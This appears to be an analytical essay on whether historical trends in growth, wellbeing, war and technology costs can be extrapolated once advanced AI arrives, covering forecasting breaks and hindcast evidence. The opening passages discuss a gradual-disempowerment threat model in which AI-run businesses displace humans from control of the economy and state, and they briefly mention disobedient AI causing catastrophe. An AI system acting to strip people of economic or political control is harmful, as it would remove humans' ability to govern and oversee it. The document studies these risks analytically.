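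In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people get richer through investments or government payments but lose control over the economy and the state, and the usual measures of wellbeing could keep improving throughout. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. Extra output would then support more machines, much as extra food in Malthus's account supported more people.

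No one needs to plan any of this. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Attempts to fix one part of the problem can also make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on the government for their living when it no longer needed them.

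*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, gives the best reply. Humans as a group can lose their wages and still have income, because people will still own the companies and computers. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from new AI systems may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax whatever is left. The owners can use AI to invest their money and to warn them of threats to their position. The essay therefore considers all humans losing power to obedient AI about ten times less likely than a few people gaining extreme power or disobedient AI causing a catastrophe.

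This is persuasive about humanity as a whole but offers little comfort to most individuals. The essay accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and that states would have less reason to serve everyone else. Past gains in wellbeing came from improvements in the lives of billions of ordinary people, so the link between growth and general welfare would still break if only the owners of capital kept their influence. A commenter on the essay adds that losing your savings is much less serious if you can still work. Someone who lives entirely on investments or a pension has nothing to fall back on if the state fails to protect them.

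Another argument in the essay is that a gradual problem gives people time to notice and respond. Jedlička (2026) develops this point in *Why do we need social singularity?* He observes that scenarios of gradual decline include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that slows the decline. In these scenarios, people watch themselves lose power without striking, protesting or electing governments that promise to stop it. He compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which customers cause a bank to fail by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may act long before it does.

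Jedlička also points out that Kulveit and colleagues are extrapolating. They describe their scenario as following from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", so it can fail for the same reasons as an optimist's forecast. If he is right, steady decline is less likely, but a good outcome isn't much more likely, because he expects serious social conflict. Still, Kulveit and colleagues identify a plausible cause of past gains and explain how AI could weaken it, so an optimist who relies on the old trend needs to explain what would replace that cause.

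### Progress and the end of the story

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different problem: no chart of past progress can show how humanity ends. He imagines speeding up every kind of progress, including science, wealth and moral norms, so that the world reaches each stage one year earlier. Whether this is good depends on whether it also makes humanity end one year earlier.

For example, suppose quality of life is 1 in the first year and rises by 1 each year to reach 10 in the tenth, and humanity then dies out. Speeding up progress by a year means starting at 2.

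| Case | Quality of life over the years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at its normal pace | 1, 2, 3 … 10 | 55 |
| Faster progress, and the end comes on the same date | 2, 3, 4 … 11 | 65 |
| Faster progress, and the end comes a year earlier | 2, 3, 4 … 10 | 54 |

Faster progress would bring a deadly invention sooner, but it would not change the date an asteroid arrives. In the case of the invention, people get nothing in return for the year they skipped. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song overall.

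The first few years look equally good in both cases, so we could not tell which case we are in, even with perfect data on past improvements. Ord calls himself a natural optimist and does not claim that progress is harmful. He wants someone to fill this gap in the argument for progress.

His own numbers suggest a partial answer. In the table, faster progress gains 10 if the date of the end is fixed and loses 1 if it is not. Speeding up is therefore worthwhile on average if the chance that the date is fixed is more than 1 in 11. Ord makes a similar calculation and considers it a promising defence of progress. The defence works only if life in the final years would be much better than it is now, and it does not show that the end is far off.

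Another defence is that progress protects people, since a more advanced society might be able to deflect an asteroid. Ord replies that the natural risk of extinction seems small, as humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries suggests that it is below 1 in 1,000 per century, while progress has created new dangers, such as nuclear weapons. Several people responded to Ord that progress may still be safer than stagnation, because a society that stops advancing may decline and become more vulnerable. Ord agrees that his argument does not rule this out.

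Ord's argument is about whether to speed up progress, but it also limits what a forecaster can infer from past gains. Although two centuries of falling child mortality are good evidence about medicine, they are very weak evidence about whether a future invention will be deadly.

### Whether survivors can trust their own history

Ord's estimate of natural risk relies on humanity's long survival. Some researchers doubt that survival is good evidence, because nobody would be here to notice if humanity had died out. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore underestimate how often the worst disasters happen. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have survived to observe.

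Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already illustrated the idea with a simple model. Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption happens in a given period with probability P, and that humanity survives such an eruption with probability Q. Among worlds that still have people, the share with an eruption in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković sets the chance of an eruption at P = 0.5 and the chance of surviving one at Q = 0.1. Out of 1,000 worlds, 500 have an eruption, and people survive in 50 of those. People also survive in the 500 worlds without one. So only 50 of the 550 surviving worlds, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past, even though the true chance was 1 in 2. Ćirković concludes that survivors would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows as eruptions get deadlier.

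The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the conclusion does not follow. People looking at their own past don't know P and are trying to estimate it. Their survival is evidence about P, because life seldom lasts long on a very dangerous planet.

In a numerical example, a million dangerous planets each have a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption per period, and a million safer ones each have a 1 in 11 chance. On both kinds, nine out of ten eruptions kill everyone. The table shows what happens over 11 periods.

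| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Life survives all 11 periods | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| Life survives and the record shows exactly one eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |

Suppose you live on one of these planets and find one eruption in its past. According to Ćirković's argument, survivors on a dangerous planet should expect such a record, and it is more common among them (39 percent) than among survivors on safer planets (10 percent). But so few dangerous planets still have anyone on them that you are about 70 times more likely to be on a safer one, so the observed rate of 1 in 11 is a good estimate.

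Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. The Martian would exist whatever happened on Earth, so they have no anthropic shadow to correct for and should treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same facts about eruptions, so they should reach the same conclusion.

When Rose (2024) shared the paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* on a forum, the economist Philip Trammell gave another example in the comments. Suppose the risk of extinction at the end of a year is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and both seem equally likely at first. Someone who survives the year should reduce the probability of the higher risk from 50 to about 36 percent, just as they would if the event were rain instead of extinction. Lukas Finnveden replied that with two planets, one disputed rule for reasoning about which observer you are gives 38.5 percent.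 Trammell attributes the difference, which is far smaller than a factor of 5.5, to a separate puzzle about how many observers there will ever be.

Thomas seems to be right, so doubters should not use the anthropic shadow to dismiss humanity's long survival as evidence. But this barely helps an optimist about AI. The model assumes that an eruption is equally likely in every period, which is reasonable for volcanoes. Humanity spent nearly all of its 2,000 centuries without any technology that could have wiped it out, so its survival is almost no evidence about the risk from a new one.

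### Averages that depend on rare disasters

Even a record of familiar dangers can mislead if most of the harm comes from a few events. Suppose wars usually kill 1,000 people a year, but each year there is a 1 percent chance of a war that kills a million. The long-run average is about 11,000 deaths a year. Yet 80 years could pass without a great war, with a probability of 45 percent, and people living through those years would measure an average of only 1,000. They might conclude that their world had become more peaceful when the risk had not changed. By the usual statistical standard, it would take about 300 years without a great war to reject the 1 percent figure.

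Real wars also vary enormously in size. Clauset's chapter *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. A new war began about every two years on average, but the longest gap was 18 years.

Relatively few large wars between states have occurred since 1945, a period many people call the long peace. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether this peace marks a real change. He built models in which the underlying risk of war never changes and found that they often produce quiet periods like this one, as well as violent periods like 1914 to 1945. He calculates that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend, and infers that it may be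 more fragile than its proponents believe.

This does not show that the risk of war has stayed the same, because with so few large wars to count, a real fall could easily go undetected. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset says the debate is hard to settle because war is rare and "there are multiple ways to formalize the notion of a trend". For example, world population has more than tripled since 1945, so if the chance of a war that kills ten million people had stayed constant, each person's risk of dying in one would still have fallen by more than two-thirds. The test also doesn't account for what historians know about causes. Nuclear deterrence and trade may have made great wars less likely, even if it takes another century of data to confirm it.

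Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb reached a similar conclusion from about 2,000 years of conflicts. The largest wars account for so many of the deaths that the average death toll in the historical record is probably well below the true long-run average. They also found no trend in the time between very large wars. Taleb had earlier called the long peace a statistical illusion, and Pinker replied in 2012 that he had never made the claim Taleb was attacking. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker argues that violence has declined, but he also discusses the extreme variation in the size of wars and does not promise that another great war will never happen. His defence is fair, but it means that people who cite the book as a reason to expect peace need a further argument.

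The statistical problem is much smaller for most other measures of wellbeing. More than a hundred million children are born every year, and no single event causes most child deaths, so a long decline in child mortality is unlikely to be luck. If AI mainly changes medicine, schools or wages, its effects should show up in these measures fairly soon. But if it mainly changes the chance of a war or an engineered pandemic, several decades without either could pass before anyone could tell whether the risk had doubled or halved.

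Optimists should probably worry more about the possible loss of people's economic and political importance than about the gaps in the historical record, because that loss is a specific reason AI could stop past gains from continuing. But the possibility does not justify a confident forecast of decline without evidence about who will own and control AI systems, whether those systems will do what people want, and how governments and voters will respond.

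## When a break makes past data unreliable

Wars, oil shocks and financial crises repeatedly ruined economists' forecasts long before AI. Since the 1990s, Michael Clements and David Hendry have studied which kinds of change do the most damage. Their main finding is that systematic forecast errors usually come from a location shift, such as a lasting change in the normal growth rate, and seldom from a wrong model alone.

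A wrong model can still forecast fairly well. Suppose growth is 3 percent in years when oil is cheap and 1 percent in years when it is expensive, and the two kinds of year are equally common. A forecaster who knows nothing about oil and always predicts 2 percent will be one point too low half the time and one point too high the other half. The errors average out to zero and are no bigger than the forecaster's past errors. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) show in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that, more generally, leaving out a variable does not bias a forecast as long as the variable's average stays the same, because the rest of the model already includes its average effect.

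They then imagine a researcher who knows exactly what process produced the past data. If normal growth shifts, even her forecasts will miss in the same direction every year until she changes her estimate of normal growth. If growth instead becomes more sensitive to oil prices, while normal growth and the average oil price stay the same, her errors get larger but still cancel out. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, call shifts like the one in normal growth "the key culprit" when forecasts go wrong.

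So ignoring trade, schooling and interest rates is not much of a flaw in the 2 percent trend. A critic needs a reason to think the normal growth rate will change. AI could be one, because the trend leaves it out and its role in the economy is growing. Ignoring AI did not make forecasts worse when AI did almost no work. It will still make little difference if AI only replaces earlier inventions as a source of growth, as Jones suggests it might. If AI instead adds to growth from other sources, forecasters who ignore it will make systematic errors.

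### Two simple forecasting rules

Suppose normal growth rises from 2 to 5 percent in year 2 and stays there. One forecaster uses a fixed rule and always predicts 2 percent. Another uses a last-year rule and predicts the previous year's growth rate.

| Year | Actual growth | Fixed rule predicts | Error | Last-year rule predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 3 | 2% | 3 |
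| 3 | 5% | 2% | 3 | 5% | 0 |
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 3 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 5% | 2% | 3 | 5% | 0 |

The fixed rule is 3 points too low every year from year 2 onwards, while the last-year rule is wrong only once. Most economic models contain a milder version of the fixed rule, because after any disturbance their forecasts move back towards a normal level or growth rate. This works well after an ordinary recession, but after a location shift each new forecast moves back towards an average that no longer applies. On a chart, the forecasts stick out from the actual data like spines, so Castle and Hendry, in *Can Economists Forecast the Future?*, call the result a hedgehog graph.

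The last-year rule is less accurate than the fixed rule when there is no break. If growth alternates between 3 and 1 percent, the fixed rule is wrong by 1 point each year and the last-year rule by 2. More realistically, suppose chance events push growth above or below 2 percent by about 1 point in a typical year (a standard deviation of 1). The fixed rule then has a typical error of 1 point, and the last-year rule √2, or about 1.4, because last year's chance events affect its forecast and this year's affect the outcome.

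The last-year rule's disadvantage grows over longer periods. For average growth over the next ten years, the fixed rule has a typical error of 0.3 points, compared with about 1.05 for the last-year rule. Chance variation mostly averages out over the ten years, but the last-year rule assumes that one year's growth, even if unusual, will continue for the whole decade.

The last-year rule does better than the fixed rule once a shift is larger than a typical year's variation, which is 1 point here. After a shift of d points, the average squared error is d² + 1 for the fixed rule and 2 for the last-year rule. Forecasters can compromise by averaging the last few years. A four-year average has a typical error of only 1.12 points when nothing changes, but it takes four years to adjust fully to a shift.

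Castle, Clements and Hendry compare these rules to insurance, since the forecaster accepts larger random errors in return for protection against a long run of errors in one direction. The protection starts only after the break, so in year 2 the last-year rule was just as wrong as the fixed one. Because AI had not visibly changed growth by late 2026, a rule that follows recent data would give much the same forecast for 2040 as the old trend. These rules can help forecasters recover quickly from a break caused by AI, but not judge whether to expect one.

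### How Britain kept forecasting a recovery

Britain's official forecasts show how long a location shift can go unrecognised. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent body set up in 2010, produces the economic forecasts the government uses to plan taxes and spending. One of its most important judgements is about productivity, measured as output per hour worked.

According to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2017), productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year before the 2008 financial crisis but by only 0.2 percent a year in the five years before the report. The OBR had repeatedly forecast that growth would rise back towards its long-run average, because it thought the causes of the weakness were temporary.

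The OBR's explanations for weak productivity were reasonable when it gave them. At first, firms seemed to be keeping workers they did not need until demand recovered, but this became less plausible once firms began hiring again. The OBR then put more weight on damaged banks, which were slow to move money to more productive businesses, but the banks recovered too. Later it expected low unemployment to push up wages and so encourage firms to save labour, but by 2017 this had not happened. Productivity rose by 1.5 percent in the year to the end of 2016, then weakened again in what the OBR called "yet another false dawn".

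The OBR lowered its assumption about long-run productivity growth in stages. At a May 2026 hearing recorded in the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026), David Miles of the OBR counted five cuts since 2010 and recalled the assumption falling from about 2.2 percent to 1.7, 1.5, 1.3 and finally 1 percent. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) explains that the OBR made the last cut because productivity had fallen short of its forecasts despite several substantial downgrades.

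A simple rule would have done better than the OBR. *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2026) compares the OBR's forecasts with a method that estimates normal growth from the previous two years. For forecasts made before the pandemic, the method is substantially more accurate from about five quarters ahead. When data up to 2025 are included, the two perform similarly up to about ten quarters ahead, and beyond that the OBR does increasingly badly. The comparison is fair in that it uses only data available when the OBR made each forecast. But Castle, Hendry and Martinez are testing their own method on a series that slowed down and stayed slow, where a rule based on recent data should do well.

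Miles defends the delays, arguing that the OBR has good reason to wait for clear evidence because its forecasts affect government budgets. If it reacted to every weak year, taxes and spending would swing with the data. But waiting doesn't guarantee good timing. A month before the November 2025 cut, Thwaites and Christensen noted in *Trend setters* (2025) that the most recent productivity data had, if anything, been good news.

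The British experience suggests that experts could spend years dismissing a break caused by AI as temporary. They could also make the opposite mistake, since anyone who announced a new era of faster growth in 2016 would have been wrong within months. Forecasters who call a change temporary should therefore say when they expect it to end, and those who call it permanent should say how long it must last to confirm their view.

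A moderate effect of AI might be especially hard to recognise in Britain. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR thinks AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth within ten years, though the OBR considers the effect highly uncertain. Even if all of this were added to the current assumption of 1 percent, growth would reach only 1.8 percent, which is below the average before the crisis. Some people would probably see it as the recovery they had been expecting since 2010.

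### When people respond to new conditions

Relationships in economic data can also break because people change their behaviour. When the rules change, people adapt, so relationships estimated under the old rules may no longer hold. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 about the models governments used to compare policies, and economists now call it the Lucas critique.

The best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. For years, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so governments seemed able to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. In the 1970s, many countries had both high inflation and high unemployment.

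Changes in the law can have a similar effect. *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) describes a model of how much money people in Britain held, based on prices, incomes and the interest they gave up by holding it. In 1984 a new law allowed banks to pay interest on accounts that allowed withdrawals at any time. Holding money suddenly cost people much less, so they held more of it than the old relationship implied. The earlier data on prices and incomes would not have revealed that the law was about to change.

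The critique applies to some forecasts of explosive growth. For example, Erdil and Besiroglu's path to 30 percent growth requires a saving rate close to the historical one in Western countries. But people chose to save that much when incomes grew by about 2 percent a year. Expecting to be ten times richer in a decade would give them less reason to save, while very high returns on AI investment would give them more. We can't tell from the historical rate which effect would be stronger.

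Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This advice is harder to follow with AI because the technology is changing too. Jones and Tonetti partly follow it, since firms in their model respond to the cost of machines. But they still take the pace of automation from past data.

The Lucas critique shows only that a relationship could change. Many economic relationships have survived large changes in policy, so a critic needs to say whose behaviour would change and why. The critique also applies to forecasts of decline. Jedlička uses a version of it against *Gradual Disempowerment*, objecting that people who saw themselves losing power would strike or vote differently.

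### What break tests can detect

Statisticians have developed tests for breaks, and the simplest is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. The forecaster picks a date, fits one model to all the data, and then fits separate models to the data before and after that date. Two models always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

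F = ((S − S₁ − S₂) / k) / ((S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k))

S is the sum of squared errors for the single model, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two separate models. There are n observations, and each model estimates k quantities. A large F is evidence of a break.

For example, suppose growth alternates between 1 and 3 percent for ten years, then is 4 percent in the next year and 6 percent in the year after. A single average over all twelve years is 2.5 percent, which gives S = 27. Separate averages of 2 and 5 percent give S₁ = 10 and S₂ = 2. With k = 1, F is 15 divided by 1.2, or 12.5, well above the value of about 5 that statisticians usually require here. If the test used only the first year after the break, F would be 3.3 and the test would not detect the change. The test needs enough data from after the break to distinguish a new regime from an unusual year.

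Forecasters often don't know when a break happened. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a widely used method that searches the data for one or more breaks and estimates their dates. Searching requires stronger evidence than testing one chosen date, because if you check enough dates, one will look like a break by chance.

The estimated date of a break can be quite imprecise. Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, note that the usual 95 percent range for the date often contains the true date much less than 95 percent of the time. They also ignore possible breaks in the first and last tenths of the data, because the test needs enough observations on each side of a break. Under the same rule, a test on annual growth since 1876 could find no break after about 2011, before modern AI existed.

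The time a test needs to detect a shift depends mainly on the shift's size. Suppose normal growth has been 2 percent a year and chance moves actual growth 2 points away from that in a typical year. If normal growth rises by d points, the new average becomes statistically distinguishable from the old one after about (1.96 × 2 / d)² years.

| New normal growth rate | Years of data needed after the break |
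|---|---|
| 2.5% | 62 |
| 3% | 16 |
| 4.5% | 3 |
| 5% | 2 |
| 30% | 1 |

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the forecaster knew the old average and the date of the break exactly, and about half the time chance would make the wait longer. Even so, the first row shows that it could take most of a lifetime to confirm a rise to 2.5 percent from growth data, the rate that Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation reaches in 2075. Growth of 30 percent would be obvious without a test. Tests on growth data would be most useful if AI raised growth to around 4 or 5 percent, as Moll and Imas expect, and even then they could only confirm a break that had already happened.

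Whether a series has broken also depends on which model a forecaster uses. Clements and Hendry give the example of a switch from one set of values to another, which breaks a simple model but not one that already includes the switch. Growth of 30 percent would be a break from the 2 percent trend but not from Roodman's hyperbolic curve, which predicts it. The slowdown in population growth was a break from that curve, although the trend in incomes hardly changed. A claim that AI will or won't cause a break therefore means little unless it specifies which pattern would break.

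### How much of the past to use

A forecaster who suspects a break has to decide how much old data to keep. Keeping more years makes the estimate more precise, because chance events average out, but it raises the risk of including data from before the break.

Suppose normal growth rose from 2 to 3 percent ten years ago, and chance again moves growth by 2 points in a typical year. The table shows how well averages over different windows estimate the new rate.

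| Years of data in the average | Error from out-of-date years (points) | Typical error from chance (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.95 |

The five-year average is almost as bad as the 150-year one, although every year in it comes from the new regime. The best window in the table includes two years from before the break, because the extra data reduce random error by more than they increase error from bias. Altansukh and Osborn cite earlier work showing that including some older data often helps in this way.

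In practice, nobody knows the date of a break so precisely. Altansukh and Osborn therefore take every plausible date, make a forecast from the data after each one, and average the forecasts. This typically performed well in their simulations and for US productivity growth. They also report, from earlier research, that averaging over many windows of data works best when breaks are small, while a single well-chosen window can be better after a large break, which is easier to date.

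A close fit to past data does not guarantee good forecasts either. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2023), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted a simple equation to monthly British GDP in 2019 and 2020, when lockdowns caused the largest fall on record. The equation described those two years very badly but forecast the next eighteen months well. When they added seven adjustments for the lockdowns, it fitted the data extremely well but forecast poorly. The unexplained collapse had pushed the simple equation towards predicting that next month would be like this month, which accidentally made it a version of the last-year rule.

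When growth data span thousands of years, how far back to look depends on the question. Data from 1400 are almost useless for estimating normal growth today, and including them in an average would be silly. But estimating how often normal growth has changed requires a record that includes several changes, and the 150 years since 1870 contain none for the United States.

### Whether anyone could forecast the break

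Castle, Fawcett and Hendry list six conditions that forecasters must meet to predict a break. They illustrate the conditions with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which followed an undersea earthquake near Sumatra. The last column of the table applies the same conditions to a break in economic growth caused by AI.

| Condition | The 2004 tsunami | AI and economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Causes exist before the break | Yes, stress had built up along a fault | Yes, AI would first have to become able and cheap enough to do much more work |
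| Relevant information exists | Partly, since later work showed that the stress was measurable | Partly, in data on computing costs, AI's abilities and its use at work |
| Forecasters have it in time | No, the Indian Ocean lacked the warning sensors that the Pacific had | Partly, since data on use at work are patchy |
| A forecasting model includes it | Yes for a wave already under way, as in the Pacific | Partly, in models that must assume or borrow key numbers |
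| There is a practical way to choose the right model | Yes, from physics | No, because there is no earlier case to test the models on |
| The forecasts are accurate enough to use | Yes, once sensors track the wave | No |

The last two conditions are the hardest to meet for AI. Jones and Tonetti's two simulations range from a slight rise in growth by 2075 to a possible explosion around 2060. A forecast with that range may help people prepare for different possibilities, but they cannot use it to predict when a break will happen or how large it will be.

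Economics in general has a poor record of forecasting breaks. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry say they have no clear example of economists forecasting one before it occurred. In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, some warning signs were available, such as risky mortgages and heavy borrowing, but others became known only later, including large loans that banks had kept off their balance sheets. The crisis also depended on decisions that officials could have made differently, such as letting the bank Lehman Brothers fail. A break caused by AI could likewise depend on laws or company decisions that nobody has made yet.

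They also point out that if one series breaks because of another, the other must have broken first. Someone who expects AI to change economic growth should therefore look for an earlier break in something closer to AI, such as the rate at which firms automate tasks. This rule fails when a steady change crosses a threshold, as in Karnofsky's example of boiling water.

Whether a break is predictable can depend on what the forecaster can see. In 1769 a Maori in New Zealand could not have known that Captain Cook was about to arrive, but an observer on the Moon with a good telescope could have followed his ship. People inside AI companies may see some technical changes coming before the public does. They have less of an advantage in predicting how quickly hospitals, builders and governments will adopt AI, which matters just as much for growth.

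A successful warning may look like a false alarm, as with the ozone layer. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry compare this to having your car's brakes repaired and then avoiding an accident by making an emergency stop, after which you would not complain to the garage that the accident never happened.

Forecasters may be able to predict how a break will unfold even when they cannot predict the break itself. Nobody could predict when the Sumatra earthquake would strike, but sensors could have tracked the tsunami and warned people on distant coasts. A rapid rise in automation could give similar warning if it took several years to spread from software to the rest of the economy. Predicting how a break will unfold seems more realistic than predicting the year it will begin.

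### A short test for any trend

Before extending a trend past the arrival of advanced AI, a forecaster can ask what has caused the trend, whether AI would affect that cause, and which other data series would change first. The table gives rough answers for some of the trends in the earlier sections.

| Trend | Likely causes | Would AI act on them? | What might change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income growth in rich countries | Machines taking over tasks, and a growing number of researchers | Yes, on both | The share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year |
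| Falling child mortality | Cheap treatments, with the money and staff to deliver them | Mostly indirectly | Vaccination rates and health budgets in the poorest countries |
| Falling extreme poverty | Growth in poor countries, perhaps through exports made with cheap labour | Yes, possibly for the worse | Factory jobs and export orders in low-wage countries |
| Governments that serve their citizens | The state's need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Yes | The share of tax revenue that comes from wages |
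| No great war since 1945 | Disputed, and may include luck | Unclear | Nothing reliable |

Tests of what AI systems can do may move earlier still, but they are further removed from the trends themselves.

No single early series is enough to show a break, because each can change for other reasons. For example, computers' share of US business income should rise if AI can replace other inputs, but it could also rise for a few years because companies had bought too many data centres. A rise in that share would be much stronger evidence of a break if machines were also taking over remaining human tasks much faster than the historical 1.7 percent a year.

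## How well extrapolation has predicted technology, including AI

Engineers and economists have extrapolated technology trends for decades, so there is enough history to test the method. The usual test is a hindcast, in which a researcher makes a forecast using only data up to a chosen past year, then compares it with what happened.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well six rules would have predicted the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of past data for each. One well-known rule, the general form of Moore's law, is that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another, Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, is that cost falls by the same percentage every time total production to date doubles.

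Moore's law suggests that costs fall with time whatever anyone does, while Wright's law suggests that they fall because people learn by making more of something. If Wright's law is right, a government could make solar panels cheaper by buying a lot of them.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good, because production of nearly all these technologies grew roughly exponentially. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 7 percent a year, and both laws give the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found that when one law led to a large error, the other usually did too, and in the same direction.

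A forecaster can be right for decades without knowing what causes the progress, but the cause matters when production changes pace. A sudden surge in output would bring costs down sooner under Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, but not under Moore's law, which ties it to time.

### How large the errors are

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far off such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the shock left it. The forecaster estimates the drift from past changes and extends it. The variance of the forecast error is then approximately:

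K²(τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first part, K²τ, comes from τ years of new shocks. The second part, K²τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift. The average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ².

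For example, K = 0.1 means that shocks move the cost by about 10 percent in a typical year. For a forecast ten years ahead from ten years of data, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10) = 0.2, so the standard deviation is about 0.45. This is measured in logarithms of cost, so one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.45, or about 1.6. If a cost of 100 has been falling by about 10 percent a year, the forecast is 37, with a one-standard-deviation range from 24 to 58.

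Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with more than 6,000 forecasts, each based on only five past changes. Errors grew the further ahead the forecasts went, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for this fits well. The table applies both versions to the example.

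| Years ahead | Typical error, simple formula | Typical error, allowing for runs of good and bad years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.1 |
| 5 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.8 |
| 20 | factor of 2.2 | factor of 2.8 |

Forecasts can still be useful despite these large errors. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Extending that decline gives a price of about 15 cents in 2030, and Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5 percent chance that the 2030 price would be above the 2013 price.

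Detailed models did worse on solar power. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from energy models of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6 percent a year and none exceeded 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. Extending the long-run decline in module prices would have come much closer. Experts made the opposite error on nuclear power, underestimating its cost in the United States by a factor of about three for decades.

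Some of the 53 trends changed course, and Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors reflect those changes, but they conclude that such breaks were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. Using more years of data, up to the 16 they tested, also reduced the errors, as one would expect if most of the trends were stable.

This is good evidence for extrapolation, though the choice of sample makes it look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Even for the remaining 53, forecasts more than about a decade ahead tended to predict slightly faster progress than occurred.

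Tests like this are also rare. For their review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched 5,498 articles and found 327 that seemed to extrapolate a technology trend. Only 25 described their methods and data clearly and checked their forecasts against data they had held back. Newer machine-learning methods have become popular, but Tsai and colleagues think it is too early to say whether these methods beat traditional ones.

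### The search for sudden jumps

A method that works on average can still miss a rare, sudden change. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, searched 38 technological trends for such changes. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

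They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred. In many cases the earlier trend was too vague to extrapolate. Only 14 of the 39 largest jumps clearly departed from a well-defined trend, and ten events accounted for all 14. The table shows six of those events.

| Event | What jumped | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
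| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

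Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, clear jump. The share for technology in general is probably much lower, since the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet, an influential neural network, won the main competition in 2012.

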